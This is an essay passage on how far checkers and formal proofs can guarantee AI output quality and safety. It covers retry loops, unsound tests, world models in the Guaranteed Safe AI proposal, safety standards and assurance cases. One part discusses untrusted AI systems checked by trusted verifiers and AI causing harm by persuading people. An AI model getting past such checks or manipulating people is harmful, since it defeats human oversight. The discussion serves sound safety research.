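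Averaging δ over tasks can also make the formula underestimate the number of attempts. If half of the tasks have a δ of 0.9 and the other half 0.01, the average δ is 0.455 and the formula gives about 9 attempts. The true average is about 202, nearly all of them on the hard tasks. If no program can meet the specification, δ is 0 for at least one stage and the loop never ends.

The four stages also only move forward, but a failed proof often means the code is wrong. If every failure sent the model back to the first stage, it would need 30 attempts on average instead of 8 when δ is 0.5.

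Checking each output can remove the need to analyse the model for correctness, but planning still requires analysis. A company that wants to know how long a task will take, or whether the model can do it at all, needs to know δ, which depends on the model and the task. Estimating δ in advance is much the same problem as predicting failures.

The model's error rate also matters if the checker is unsound, as ordinary software tests are. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 1% of incorrect ones. If half of the model's attempts are correct, about 1% of the accepted programs are wrong. If only 1% of its attempts are correct, about half of the accepted programs are wrong, because the loop continues until a program passes. With a sound checker, every accepted program satisfies the specification, whatever the model's error rate.

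### Where specifications run out

Suppose a model summarises a 40-page inspection report on a bridge in 200 words. Software can check the summary's length and whether every quotation and number in it appears in the report. The summary can pass these checks and still leave out a crack in the main support. To rule that out, a specification would have to define which findings matter, and that depends on who is reading and why.

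Advice is even harder to check, because whether someone should take a job in another city, for example, depends on what they want and on things that haven't happened yet. Human ratings of a model's advice are useful evidence of its quality. People could also train a second model to predict those ratings and use it as a checker, but a proof would then be only about the second model's verdict, not about whether the advice is good.

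Physical effects raise a different problem because they depend on more than the program's outputs. A proof can establish that a program never commands two motors to turn in opposite directions, because that is a fact about its outputs. Proving that a robot never injures anyone also requires a description of motors, floors and people. Even effects on other software can be impractical to verify, since a proof that a program's messages never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server would require the code of every server it might contact.

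### Can a proof cover the physical world?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes to deal with this by writing the description down. Its framework has a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

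For a simple case, imagine that an AI system controls a pump that fills a 100-litre tank. The tank contains 70 litres, and the system proposes to run the pump for five minutes. The world model states that the pump delivers at most 5 litres a minute. The specification is that the tank must not overflow. The verifier calculates

70 + 5 × 5 = 95

and approves the plan. It doesn't need to know how the system came up with the plan, so the system could be a language model that nobody understands. But if the pump can actually deliver 7 litres a minute, the tank may end up with 105 litres, although the proof contains no mistake.

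Proofs are about symbols, and their conclusions apply to the world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. Andrew Dickson argues that this limit rules out proofs of safety against the threats people worry about most. He points out that physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of symbolic rules, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions exactly. A pump is easy to describe, but a proof that a new piece of DNA is harmless would need to cover everything it might do in a human body.

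A supporter of the proposal replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday matter, made up of the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. Even if this is true, the reply is weak, because nobody can in practice calculate from those laws how water freezes under pressure, let alone what a new molecule does to a person. Engineers instead use simplified models that work in particular situations, and take many of the numbers from experiments.

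A better reply is that engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are possible. Chip designers already do this. In one case, they split the division of double-precision numbers into smaller problems, and a computer proved the design correct in 7.5 hours. They still rely on simulation for larger parts of a chip.

Supporters also have the narrower goal of protecting software, cryptography and hardware from attacks by AI systems. An untrusted AI would submit each design with a proof, and a trusted checker would decide whether to accept it. The work on Signal shows that parts of this approach are now feasible. The approach wouldn't stop an AI system from causing harm by other means, such as persuading someone to do something dangerous.

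Supporters predicted in 2024 that AI would prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026, and it has gone well beyond that. Proofs are now much easier to produce, but a better prover can't correct a wrong pump rate in the world model. The newsletter *July October 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* also warns that investment in formal methods doesn't lead to AI security by default, and that people have to direct the new tools at security problems.

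### The view from safety engineering

Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University who spent 20 years working on formal methods, thinks current AI systems are unsuitable for any serious application, mainly because they lack compositionality. A system is compositional if one can understand it from what its parts do and how they fit together. For example, a programmer who uses a verified sorting routine only needs to know that it sorts, not how. Different teams can therefore build and check different parts of a large program.

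Boiten argues that no part of a neural network has a job that anyone could specify and test separately. The whole system therefore has to be tested at once, and it has far too many possible inputs to test them all. If its outputs are random, a correct answer in a test shows only that the system can answer correctly, not that it usually will. Retraining to fix one fault may cause others elsewhere.

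Boiten goes too far in saying that these systems have no internal structure related to what they do. Gross and colleagues' proofs relied on such structure in small transformers. But nobody has divided a large language model into parts with separate specifications, and his criticism mostly holds for the systems that companies sell.

It also explains why neural networks fit badly into existing safety standards. The strictest of the four levels in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, allows continuously operating equipment fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this through testing would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years.

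For software, the standard therefore relies heavily on the development process. Developers write down requirements, trace each one to a part of the program, test the parts separately, and measure how much of the code the tests have run. None of this works well for a transformer. No particular weights correspond to the requirement "add correctly", and a forward pass runs much the same code for every prompt, so a single test prompt can run nearly all of the code while revealing almost nothing about other prompts. At every level except the lowest, the standard's 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults.

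Engineers can rely on the system around the model instead of the model itself. They set out their reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the tank example, they could add a float switch that cuts power to the pump at 98 litres. The argument that the tank won't overflow then depends on the switch, which engineers know how to test, whatever plan the model proposes. Boiten accepts AI in limited roles like this, where the rest of the system can reliably detect and manage the AI's errors.

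This approach requires something safe to do when a check fails. A pump can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. The switch also prevents only overflows, so a plan that left the tank empty during a fire would still get through. Each further danger needs its own specification and its own check, and these are available for some properties but not for others:

| Property | Is there a precise specification? | Is a check feasible? |
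|---|---|---|
| Two proposed factors have the right product | Yes | Yes, by multiplying them |
| A proof establishes a theorem stated in Lean | Yes | Yes, with Lean's kernel |
| The Lean theorem means what its author intended | No | Only by human review |
| A program never crashes on inputs under 64 MB | Yes, for a modelled computer | Often, if someone or some AI finds a proof |
| A program does everything its users want | Only in part | Only for the part that someone has specified |
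| A model's answer to one addition problem is right | Yes | Yes, by adding the numbers |
| A large language model adds all 20-digit numbers correctly | Yes | No known method |
| All quotations in a summary appear in the source | Yes | Yes, by searching the text |
| A summary includes everything important | No | Only by human judgement |
| A pumping plan won't make a tank overflow | Yes, given a world model | Yes, but someone has to measure the pump |
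| A new piece of DNA is harmless to people | No | Only by experiments, which can't cover every effect |
| A piece of career advice is good | No | Only by human judgement, and often only years later |
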